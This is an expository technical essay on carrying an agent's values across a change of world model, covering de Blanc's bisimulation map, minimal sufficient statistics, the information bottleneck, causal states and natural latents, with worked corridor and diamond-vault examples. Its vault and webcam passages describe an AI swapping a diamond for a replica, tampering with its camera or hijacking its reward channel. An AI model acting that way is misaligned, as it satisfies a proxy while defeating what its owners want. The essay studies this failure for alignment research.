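# Choosing what a minimal sufficient statistic must predict when translating values

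## Carrying values from one world model to another

In decision theory, an agent chooses among actions by predicting what each would lead to and scoring the results. The predictions come from a world model, which describes the states the world can be in, how those states change and what the agent observes in each. The scores come from a utility function, which gives every state a number, higher for better states. For each action, the agent multiplies each state's number by the probability that the action leads to that state, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. Sometimes an agent learns that its world model was wrong. Because its utility function was written for the old model, the agent then has to work out what it wants in terms of the new one.

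The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory observes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that researchers do not agree on what "world model" means, and use it for video generators, robot simulators and planning systems. The team's own account uses a fairly standard formal model. The world has a hidden state, the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that usually reveals only part of the state. A latent variable is anything the agent has to infer because it cannot observe it directly. Older papers on values tend to call the whole description an "ontology".

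A utility function is defined over a particular list of states and is undefined for any other state. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a given temperature. In its world model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the utility function takes the movement of atoms as its input. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. The old utility function then lacks the input it needs, even though the goal has not changed.

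The reference article *ontology identification* works through a similar case in more detail. Its agent is meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they make "carbon atom" a basic kind of thing in the model. Then the agent discovers nuclei. The sensible conclusion is that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, but the article offers no formula for this step. Without one, an agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms might decide that the best explanation of quantum experiments is a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It would then try to make diamond in the world outside that computer.

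An agent could run into the same problem long before it discovers new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Repairing the goal can also require a decision that the old goal didn't cover. For example, an agent that knows about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

A utility function over percepts, an agent's raw sensory inputs, never needs translating, because percepts stay the same whichever world model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized universal agent, works this way, maximizing the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes in its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. For example,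 an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can take over its own webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc would rather define the utility function directly in terms of external facts, which means it has to be translated when the world model changes.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent outputs one symbol, its action. The world then moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives one symbol, its observation, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A model is therefore fully specified by a table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc treats the available actions and observations as fixed features of the agent's body, so the old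 and new models share them even when they share nothing else.

The utility function U is defined on the states of the old model, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of O₀, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it into old terms and applying U. The map is stochastic, so it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

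Many maps would fit that description, but most would be useless. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical up to relabelling, φ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly identical, φ should be close to a relabelling. He expects the nearly identical case to matter in practice, since both models describe the same reality and should resemble it and each other.

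To find such a map he adds a second one going the other way, from old states to new. He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. He then adjusts the pair until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible, an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. The comparison has two parts:

- For transitions, start from a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The outcome should match what the new model predicts for the same action.
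- For observations, translate a new state into the old model and look up what the agent would observe there. This should match the observation that the new model predicts.

Both comparisons are also made in the opposite direction, with the new model replacing the old. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution substitutes for another. It is zero when the two agree and becomes large when the substitute gives a low probability to something that the true distribution makes likely. De Blanc treats each model's own prediction as the true distribution and the translated prediction as the substitute. He sums the divergences over every starting state and action, adds those for observations, and looks for the two maps that minimize the total.

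De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that one might, at a stretch, argue for the place next to the end, because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer looks wrong.

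He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that reduce the total. The program started from random values and stopped at several local optima, and the map below is the best of ten runs. The third column gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, whose value rises evenly along the old corridor (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1).

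| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Utility, right end only | Utility, rising evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should. The map also sensibly puts the extra place halfway between the two old middle places. The search used the transitions to do this, because places 2, 3 and 4 look the same to the agent and could be distinguished only by their transitions. With the graded goal, the extra place gets a middling value.

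De Blanc remarks that a round trip through both maps nearly restores the starting point. This is fair for the old corridor, where every place returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but it overstates the result for the new one. The new corridor's middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise it nearly always comes back as one of its neighbours. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when five places have to pass through four.

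He calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. He also leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors or new ways to act.

A more important limitation for values is that the utility function plays no part in choosing φ. De Blanc's criterion depends only on how well a map matches transitions and observations, and the agent applies U to the result afterwards. One map can therefore serve any goal, but nothing ensures that it preserves a difference between states that matters a great deal to someone if that difference shows up in neither the observations nor the transitions. This limitation is easy to miss in the corridor, where it causes no harm because the agent can recognize the one place it cares about by sight.

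### Measuring what a summary keeps

A second approach, called matching by prediction, matches the two models more coarsely. It uses a target, which is a variable that both models can predict. Within each model, it groups states that give the same predictions about the target into cells. It then matches each cell of the old model to the cell of the new model that gives the same predictions about the target, and carries the values across.

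Its attraction is that it does not require the two models to have similar insides. That would be a lot to ask: as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. (Their own solution relies on natural latents, latent variables that make separate observables independent of each other and that an agent can read off from each observable alone.)

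Matching by prediction requires an exact definition of discarding everything irrelevant to the target and nothing else, and two quantities from information theory help provide one. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain X is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die about 2.58 bits. The mutual information of X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, which equals the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X.

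A statistic is anything computed from data. It is sufficient for an unknown quantity if it contains all the information in the data about that quantity. *Introduction to probability and statistics* (2024) explains this with two statisticians, one who has all the data and one who has only the statistic. The statistic is sufficient if the second can do as good a job as the first. In symbols, with X for the data, Y for the unknown quantity and T for the statistic, the condition is I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The definition applies directly to world models, where X is the state of the world, Y is the target, and T is a summary of the state that predicts the target as well as the full state does.

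*Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, explains sufficiency with the usual example of coin tosses. When a coin of unknown bias is tossed n times, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, whatever the bias. Once the number of heads is known, their order therefore carries no further information about the bias, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic.

The complete record of the tosses is also sufficient, and so is a pair of counts, one for heads on odd-numbered tosses and one for heads on even-numbered tosses. Both contain more information than is needed to estimate the bias. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. The total number of heads is minimal, but the pair of counts is not, because one cannot tell from the total how the heads divide between odd and even tosses. Cavalcante and Patriota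 (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, allow the computation to fail on events of probability zero, which makes no difference in a finite example where every state has some chance of occurring. In terms of cells, a minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest grouping that loses no information about the target.

Often an exact solution of this kind saves very little. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019) note in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* that, for almost all families of distributions, no sufficient statistic stays the same size as the data grow. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced in *The information bottleneck method*, accepts some loss in return for a smaller summary. In the notation of Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*,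 it looks for the summary T that minimizes

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term is the size of the summary, measured by how much information it retains about X. The second is how much information it gives about the target Y, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 only size counts, and the best summary puts everything into a single cell. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, show that as β goes to infinity, the cells become those of the minimal sufficient statistic. For values in between, they say, each bit saved in size loses 1/β bits of prediction. They call the choice of β ad hoc, which seems right because nothing in the mathematics fixes it.

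To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose someone tosses a coin three times, and its probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, with both values equally likely beforehand.

| Summary of the three tosses | Size in bits, I(X;T) | Bits about the bias, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The full sequence | 2.880 | 0.446 |
| The number of heads | 1.989 | 0.446 |
| Whether most tosses were heads | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

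The number of heads is a better summary than the full sequence at every β, because it is smaller and equally informative. It is better than the cruder majority summary only when β is above about 14. Below that, the count's extra size outweighs the information it adds. When β is under about 2.7, keeping nothing is better than keeping the majority.

### The vault

A reduced version of the SmartVault thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is enough to compare the possible targets. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI system operates it by searching for action sequences whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks good.

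In the reduced version, the vault contains a real diamond, a glass replica or nothing, and its wall is either blue or grey. This gives six states, which are equally likely in the new world model. A camera shows whether a stone is there and what colour the wall is, but glass and diamond look identical on it. The owner values only the real diamond, so states with the diamond have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. The old world model has no replicas and therefore only four states.

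| State in the new model | Camera picture | Value to the owner | Same state in the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, blue wall | Stone, blue | 1 | Diamond, blue wall |
| Diamond, grey wall | Stone, grey | 1 | Diamond, grey wall |
| Glass, blue wall | Stone, blue | 0 | – |
| Glass, grey wall | Stone, grey | 0 | – |
| Nothing, blue wall | No stone, blue | 0 | Nothing, blue wall |
| Nothing, grey wall | No stone, grey | 0 | Nothing, grey wall |

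The value column records what the owner wants, and a good translation should reproduce it. The agent can't see that column's entries for the two glass states. It has only the old utility function, and in the old model each state produces a different picture. "There is a diamond in the vault" and "the camera shows a stone" are true in exactly the same old states, so the owner could have written down either one as the goal without noticing a difference. In the new model, the two statements are no longer true in all the same states.

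The state of the vault has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits, and the picture supplies 1.918 of them. The missing 0.667 bits are the uncertainty about whether a stone is glass or diamond, which is one bit whenever there is a stone, or two times in three. The picture always includes the colour of the wall, which doesn't matter to the owner.

So a minimal sufficient summary of the vault could keep the colour and drop the difference between glass and diamond, or do the reverse, depending on what it has to predict. Tishby and colleagues make the same observation about recorded speech. Different features of the sound are relevant when the aim is to predict the transcript than when it is to identify the speaker. They count this as a strength of their method, because in many problems the variable to be predicted is already available. An agent translating its values is not given such a variable,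 so someone has to choose one. That choice determines whether the owner's diamond is still distinct from a piece of glass after the translation.

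## How the prediction target decides which differences survive

To find the coarsest summary that still predicts a target, it helps to measure what a summary loses. Let t(x) be the cell that contains state x. The information about the target Y that disappears when an agent keeps only the cell is

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = Σ p(x) D( P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t(x)) ).

Here P(Y|x) is the probability distribution over the target given the state, P(Y|t(x)) is the distribution given only the cell, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. No term in the sum is negative, so the loss is zero only if every possible state predicts the target exactly as its cell does. Two states in the same cell must then make the same predictions as each other. Conversely, grouping all the states that make the same predictions loses nothing, because the cell predicts what each of its members predicts. The minimal sufficient statistic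 therefore puts x and x′ in one cell exactly when

P(Y|x) = P(Y|x′).

Shalizi and Crutchfield give the rule in this form. They note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already described essentially the same grouping, which he called the statistical relevance basis, while trying to explain what causation is.

*On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) gives a small example in which the state is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The target is usually the state's absolute value, but with a fixed probability it is the other possible value (2 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 2). This noise affects states 1 and −1 equally, so they give the same odds for the target, as do 2 and −2. The best summary therefore omits the sign.

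For a given Y, the minimal sufficient statistic is unique apart from the names of its cells. Any two can be computed from each other, so they divide the states in the same way. A finite model always has one, because we can group the states by their predictions, although in the worst case every state ends up alone and the summary saves nothing. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) therefore can't be right about finite models when they write, in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. Their own experiment provides a good example, since its rules ignore rotations of a sphere, which reduces 4,096 possible inputs to 64 cells.

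Y, the prediction target, is therefore the only thing left to choose. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) applies a similar idea to disagreements between people. If two people follow the same controversy, but one is estimating a safety risk and the other a threat to civil rights, they will retain different things from it.

Adding a variable to the target can split cells but never merge them, because states that give the same prediction for the larger target also give the same prediction for each part of it. But a more detailed target is not always better. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both the target and the state can be replaced by sufficient statistics without changing the best tradeoff between size and prediction. Target detail unrelated to the state, such as random grain in a camera picture, therefore preserves no differences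 between states.

### Pairing the cells of two models

The rule also allows a cell to be named by its distribution over the target, P(Y|x), which makes no mention of atoms, diamonds or anything else in the model's vocabulary. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, treats this distribution as itself a sufficient statistic, and every other sufficient statistic determines it.

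Matching by prediction pairs the old and new cells that have the same prediction, then copies each old cell's utility to every state in the matching new cell. The two models don't need shared labels for their states.

The old and new models need a shared prediction target. Camera pictures qualify if, as de Blanc assumed, the agent's sensors stay the same when its model changes. It is less clear that an owner's verdict of "good" qualifies. The old model might describe an owner who has never heard of replicas, and the new model one who has. Their verdicts are arguably two different variables with the same name, but the pairing could still be made because it depends only on the probabilities.

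Some cells may also have no partner. For example, if the new model allows for someone painting over the lens, it contains a cell that predicts a black picture, which perhaps no old state predicted. The agent could use the old cell with the closest distribution, but that extra rule needs its own justification.

When a pair does exist, whether the values survive depends on how utility varies within the cells. According to Armstrong, a summary determines a quantity that the state fixes if and only if that quantity is constant on each cell. An exact transfer of utility is therefore possible only if no cell contains two states of different value.

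If a cell does mix values, the agent has to give all its states one number. Let v(T) be the number for cell T. The average squared error is

E[(U − v(T))²] = E[Var(U|T)] + E[(E[U|T] − v(T))²].

The second term is zero when v(T) is the cell's mean utility, E[U|T], so this choice minimizes the squared error. The first term, the average variance of utility within cells, is the same whatever numbers the agent chooses, so it is the loss that comes from the target.

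De Blanc's corridor illustrates both cases. If the target is what the agent currently sees, each end is its own cell and the middle places together form another. The goal of standing at the right end transfers exactly, because every middle place has utility 0. A goal whose value rises evenly along the corridor doesn't transfer exactly, because the old middle cell contains places worth ⅓ and ⅔. The best single value for that cell is ½, which all three middle places of the new corridor receive. If the four old places are equally likely, the loss is only 1/72, but an agent using these values has no reason to prefer one middle place to another, whereas de Blanc's map gave those places different values.

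### The vault under three targets

The table compares three possible targets for the vault. The verdict in the second row comes from someone who approves whenever a stone is visible.

| Target | Cells of the new model | Size in bits | Bits about true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | Stone and blue wall; stone and grey wall; empty and blue wall; empty and grey wall | 1.918 | 0.252 | 1/6 |
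| Verdict | Stone; empty | 0.918 | 0.252 | 1/6 |
| True value | Diamond; glass or empty | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

The picture gives four cells. The two cells with a stone each contain one diamond state and one glass state, so utility there is 1 or 0 with equal probability and has a variance of ¼. A stone is present with probability ⅔, so the loss is ⅔ × ¼ = 1/6. With no summary the loss would be 2/9, so knowing the whole picture removes only a quarter of the variance in utility.

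Predicting the verdict gives two cells and the same loss. The resulting summary is exactly one bit smaller than the one for predicting the picture, because it leaves out the colour of the wall. Armstrong makes the general point that each bit of irrelevant variation in a summary adds one bit to its size without improving its prediction.

The size of a summary doesn't show whether it contains the right distinctions. The verdict and true value each divide the states into two cells, one with a third of the probability and the other with two thirds, so both summaries come to 0.918 bits. But the verdict groups glass with diamond, while true value groups glass with the empty vault. Knowing the verdict therefore removes only 0.252 of the 0.918 bits of uncertainty about true value.

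Matching cells by their predictions fails in the same way for the picture and the verdict. In the old model, the state with a diamond and a blue wall predicts a picture of a stone and a blue wall. In the new model, the cell with the same prediction contains both the diamond and the glass replica. The agent pairs the two cells and copies the old utility, so it gives the replica a utility of 1. The average squared error is 1/3, twice the unavoidable loss, because the copied value is 1 and the cell's mean utility is 1/2.

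Using the mean would not fix the agent's choices. Suppose one plan keeps the real diamond in the vault with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the vault empty, while another plan is certain to replace the diamond with glass. The plans score 0.9 and 1 with the copied utilities, and 0.45 and 0.5 with the mean. The agent chooses the replica in both cases, and would do so for any positive number assigned to the stone cells.

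Judging a target by its average loss is also a problem, because that loss depends on how common glass replicas are before the agent acts. Suppose only one stone in a thousand is glass. The variance within the stone cells is then about 0.001, and the target looks nearly perfect. But an agent that searches for plans ending in a stone cell may find that a replica is the easiest way to get there, and after that most of the stones may be glass.

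The agent can't detect the failure by testing its old model, because every stone in that model is a diamond, so both the picture and the verdict pass the test for exact transfer. It also can't choose true value as its target, because to predict a replica's value, the new model would already have to contain the number that the translation is supposed to provide.

### What a limited summary drops first

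Requiring predictions to be exactly equal is strict. With a noisy target, two states belong to different cells even if their predictions differ only in the third decimal place, and two world models will rarely agree that closely. The information bottleneck is less strict because its penalty on size removes distinctions that add too little information about the target.

Lowering β can merge exact cells but cannot divide them. Armstrong proves that, at every β, an optimal summary treats all states in an exact cell alike, because information about differences within the cell would make the summary larger without improving the prediction. For the vault, then, no β will separate glass from diamond when the target is the camera picture.

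The merging is usually a matter of degree. Tishby and colleagues show that the best summary assigns state x to group t with a probability proportional to

p(t) exp[ −β D( P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t) ) ].

A state is thus likely to join a group whose predictions resemble its own, and a larger β strengthens this tendency. But Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) prove in *Optimal Causal Inference* that, for summaries of the past that predict the future, the assignments become definite in the limit that yields the exact cells. The penalty on size must approach zero without reaching it, because at zero every sufficient summary scores equally well, including those with useless detail.

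This gradual merging does not occur with the three targets in the table, because the state of the vault fully determines each of them. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that in such cases the method jumps from one extreme to the other. In the notation used here, the exact cells are optimal when β is above 1, and a single cell is optimal when β is below 1. A very nearly deterministic target behaves almost the same way.

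Noise in the target can change which distinctions survive. Suppose the owner installs a gem detector that sometimes confuses diamond with glass, and the target consists of whether a stone is visible and the detector's reading, if there is one, but not the colour of the wall. The target still separates a stone from an empty vault with certainty, so that distinction survives at any β above 1. The distinction between diamond and glass needs a higher β, which depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common glass is.

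| Detector's accuracy | β needed if half of the stones are glass | β needed if one stone in 100 is glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 25 | 58 |

The middle column follows from a formula in Wu and Fischer's *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020). They show that, under certain conditions, a merged group begins to split when β reaches 1/ρ², where ρ is the highest correlation, within the group, between any function of the state and any function of the target. A detector that is right 60% of the time has ρ = 0.2, so its threshold is β = 25. The last column uses a more general threshold from *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). This threshold is one divided by the most information about the target that a summary can obtain per bit of its size.

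As β falls, the distinctions that carry little information about the target are lost first, and rare ones are lost sooner. The top row shows that rarity alone is harmless, so it matters only when the target is also noisy.

Above the threshold, a distinction returns gradually as β increases. With the 60% detector and equal numbers of diamonds and replicas, the best summary puts about one stone in six in the wrong group at β = 30 and about one in fifty at β = 50.

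Wu and colleagues observed the threshold in neural networks trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a fifth of the labels flipped at random. The networks did no better than guessing until β reached 3.25, above the 2.8 that the formula gives for two equally common digits. Networks with fewer units needed a higher β, so the networks' limited size may explain some of the gap. When the team used all ten digits, the first distinction to appear was between easily recognized 1s and nearly everything else. Wu and Fischer found that further distinctions appear one after another as β rises, starting with those most strongly correlated with the target.

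This order makes sense for compressing data, but it is unrelated to utility. If a good replica appears once in a hundred stones and barely affects the detector, a small summary will tend to merge it with the diamond, however much the owner cares about the difference.

The rule for forming cells carries over from finite models to continuous states, apart from exceptions of probability zero, and Armstrong's theorem also covers continuous states. Measuring a summary's size in bits is less straightforward. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, note that a continuous variable and a continuous, non-constant function of it have infinite mutual information. Very different summaries can therefore all have infinite size, so minimizing size need not find a minimal sufficient statistic. The usual remedies are to round the values or add noise.

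Random summaries create a milder complication. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) extends minimal sufficiency to summaries that include their own noise. Minimal sufficient summaries are then unique only in a looser sense, because adding an independent coin toss to a cell's label changes the summary but reveals nothing more about the state, so I(X;T) stays the same. Dubois and colleagues also point out that a sufficient summary may contain information in a form that a particular predictor cannot use. An agent that scores outcomes with a simple function of the summary could therefore miss a distinction that the summary preserves.

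## Predicting all future observations

An agent could require its summary to predict everything it will ever observe, so that nobody has to state any values in advance. This target includes every narrower one that the agent could compute from its future observations, such as tomorrow's camera picture or the number of times an alarm will ring. Enlarging a target can split cells but never merge them, so the summary keeps every distinction that any of the narrower targets would keep. It also keeps a difference that matters to people if that difference affects the probability of any future observation, even if nobody thought to mention it.

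Two models can also share this target even if they have nothing else in common. If they give the same probabilities for future observations after every possible history, they agree about which histories are equivalent. Suppose one model treats each toss of a fair coin as random, while another assumes a hidden list, fixed in advance, of all the results. Both give heads a probability of ½ after any history, so in both models all histories belong to one cell. But a hidden state of the second model includes the list and predicts every toss with certainty, which no state of the first model does. An agent therefore has to pair histories instead of hidden states. The old utility of a history is then the average utility of the states the agent might be in, given that history.

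### Causal states and tests

Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in random processes, studies cells of this kind. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state when futures of every length have the same probabilities after both. They prove that, for stationary processes with discrete observations, causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the whole future. "Causal" has a weak meaning here, close to David Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

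An agent's actions also affect what it observes. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, handle this with tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction of every other test.

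Their example has five places in a row. The "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The "reset" action sends it to the right end. The agent sees 1 if it resets the system when the system is already at the right end, and 0 otherwise. The agent knows where the system is after a reset and becomes less certain with each float.

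| Floats since the last reset | Probability of seeing 1 on resetting now | Probability of seeing 1 on floating once more, then resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The causal states follow from the table. Everything before the last reset is irrelevant, because a reset always leads to the same place. Histories with one and two floats since then give the same prediction for the next observation, as do histories with three and four, but their predictions for two steps ahead differ. No two rows have the same pair of numbers, and this pattern continues as the probabilities fall towards 0.2, so there are infinitely many causal states, one for each number of floats since the last reset.

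The two tests in the table are enough to identify the causal state, but updating their predictions requires a nonlinear rule. With linear rules, the method of Littman and colleagues finds five tests. They prove that a linear version needs at most as many tests as there are states in the smallest hidden-state model.

### Natural latents

Any two agents that make the same predictions and summarize their histories as briefly as possible have the same causal states. But an agent's concepts may not be brief summaries of its history. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variable, regardless of the internal structure of the other agent's model.

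They call the agents Alice and Bob. Both give the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent variable of their own. A latent variable Λ can have two properties:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

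A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are roughly independent given that temperature.

Their main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. They prove it with diagrams, but the exact case has a short argument. Because Λ′ is redundant, one can compute it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

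The theorem tolerates small errors. Let ε be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and let δ be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing just one of the observables. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

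The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the main theorem it is a function of any latent that mediates. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once its value is fixed. He could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. The assumption that her latent mediates is necessary, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything.

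Causal states satisfy most of this definition. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the past and the future are independent given the causal state, and the past determines the causal state by construction. But the future does not always determine which causal state the process was in. If it does, as in a process that repeats a fixed cycle, the causal state is a natural latent between past and future. Otherwise, Bob could use a mediator that does not determine Alice's causal state, such as the future itself.

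Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because someone who has seen the second batch has an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, the bound can be halved to 0.058. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

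The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of those bits remain after conditioning on the majority. For example, 600 heads and 900 heads in the first batch give the same majority but very different predictions for the second.

### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a report of it that is right 90% of the time. Only constant functions of the two always agree, and a constant does not explain their correlation. Allowing an approximate latent helps little, because a constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, and the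 toss itself leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent for someone who sees only the report.

The result also depends on how one divides the observables. Suppose the vault's owner takes a picture and runs a reliable hardness test on Monday, then repeats both on Tuesday, and nothing in the vault changes. The test shows whether the vault contains diamond, glass or nothing. One can divide these four observations by day or by instrument.

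| Division | X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | Monday's picture and test | Tuesday's picture and test | Diamond, glass or nothing, with the wall's colour (six values) |
| By instrument | Both pictures | Both tests | Stone or no stone (two values) |

If the observations are divided by instrument, into tests and pictures, the natural latent omits the difference between diamond and glass. The owner observes that difference twice, but only in the tests, so it is not redundant across the two observables. The natural latent also omits the wall's colour, which only the pictures show. A natural latent can therefore be much coarser than a summary that predicts every observation.

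Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division into observables, usually ones separated in space or time, although the mathematics does not require this separation. The agents may disagree about other observables. The division also affects the proven error bounds on the approximation, which get worse as the number of observables grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend using two observables of 500 rolls each instead of 1,000 separate ones.

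### Too much detail and too little

A statistic that must predict all future observations retains many details that nobody cares about, such as the colour of the vault's wall. In the five-place system, the probability of seeing 1 on a reset is about 0.204 after 21 floats and 0.202 after 23, yet the exact causal states still distinguish the two histories.

Extra cells do not by themselves damage a utility function, which can give them all the same number, but they make it harder to match two models. If the new model predicts that the paint will fade slightly faster, the two models' cells for a diamond in a blue vault no longer make exactly the same predictions, and the agent must use an approximate match because of a difference that is irrelevant to its goal.

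Missing distinctions are a more serious problem. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) study an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five places. It earns one reward for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and another for dropping a load at the other end. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it has a load. Having a load doesn't change its future observations, so the loaded and unloaded states at each place merge, reducing ten states to five.

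The agent could work out whether it has a load by remembering which end it visited last. But the minimal summary omits this, because it only has to predict future observations and the load doesn't affect them. It would also omit any fact about the past that leaves no trace, such as whether someone kept a promise to a person who has since died.

Baisero and Amato's closest linear approximation to the rewards gives half a reward for being at either end, with or without a load. The best plan under this approximation is to go to one end and stay there. On the real task, that plan had an average return (total discounted reward) of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the correct plan and 1.2 for acting at random. Of 63 test problems, mostly from a standard collection, 8 had rewards that no linear function of the predictions reproduced. That is a minority, but the problems' designers had chosen the observations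 and rewards together, so the proportion may be a poor guide to what would happen with human values and a camera.

### Whose observations, for how long and under which actions

These agents may simply observe too little. But the phrase "all future observations" also leaves open whose sensors count, how far ahead to look and which actions the agent might take, and each of these choices changes the cells.

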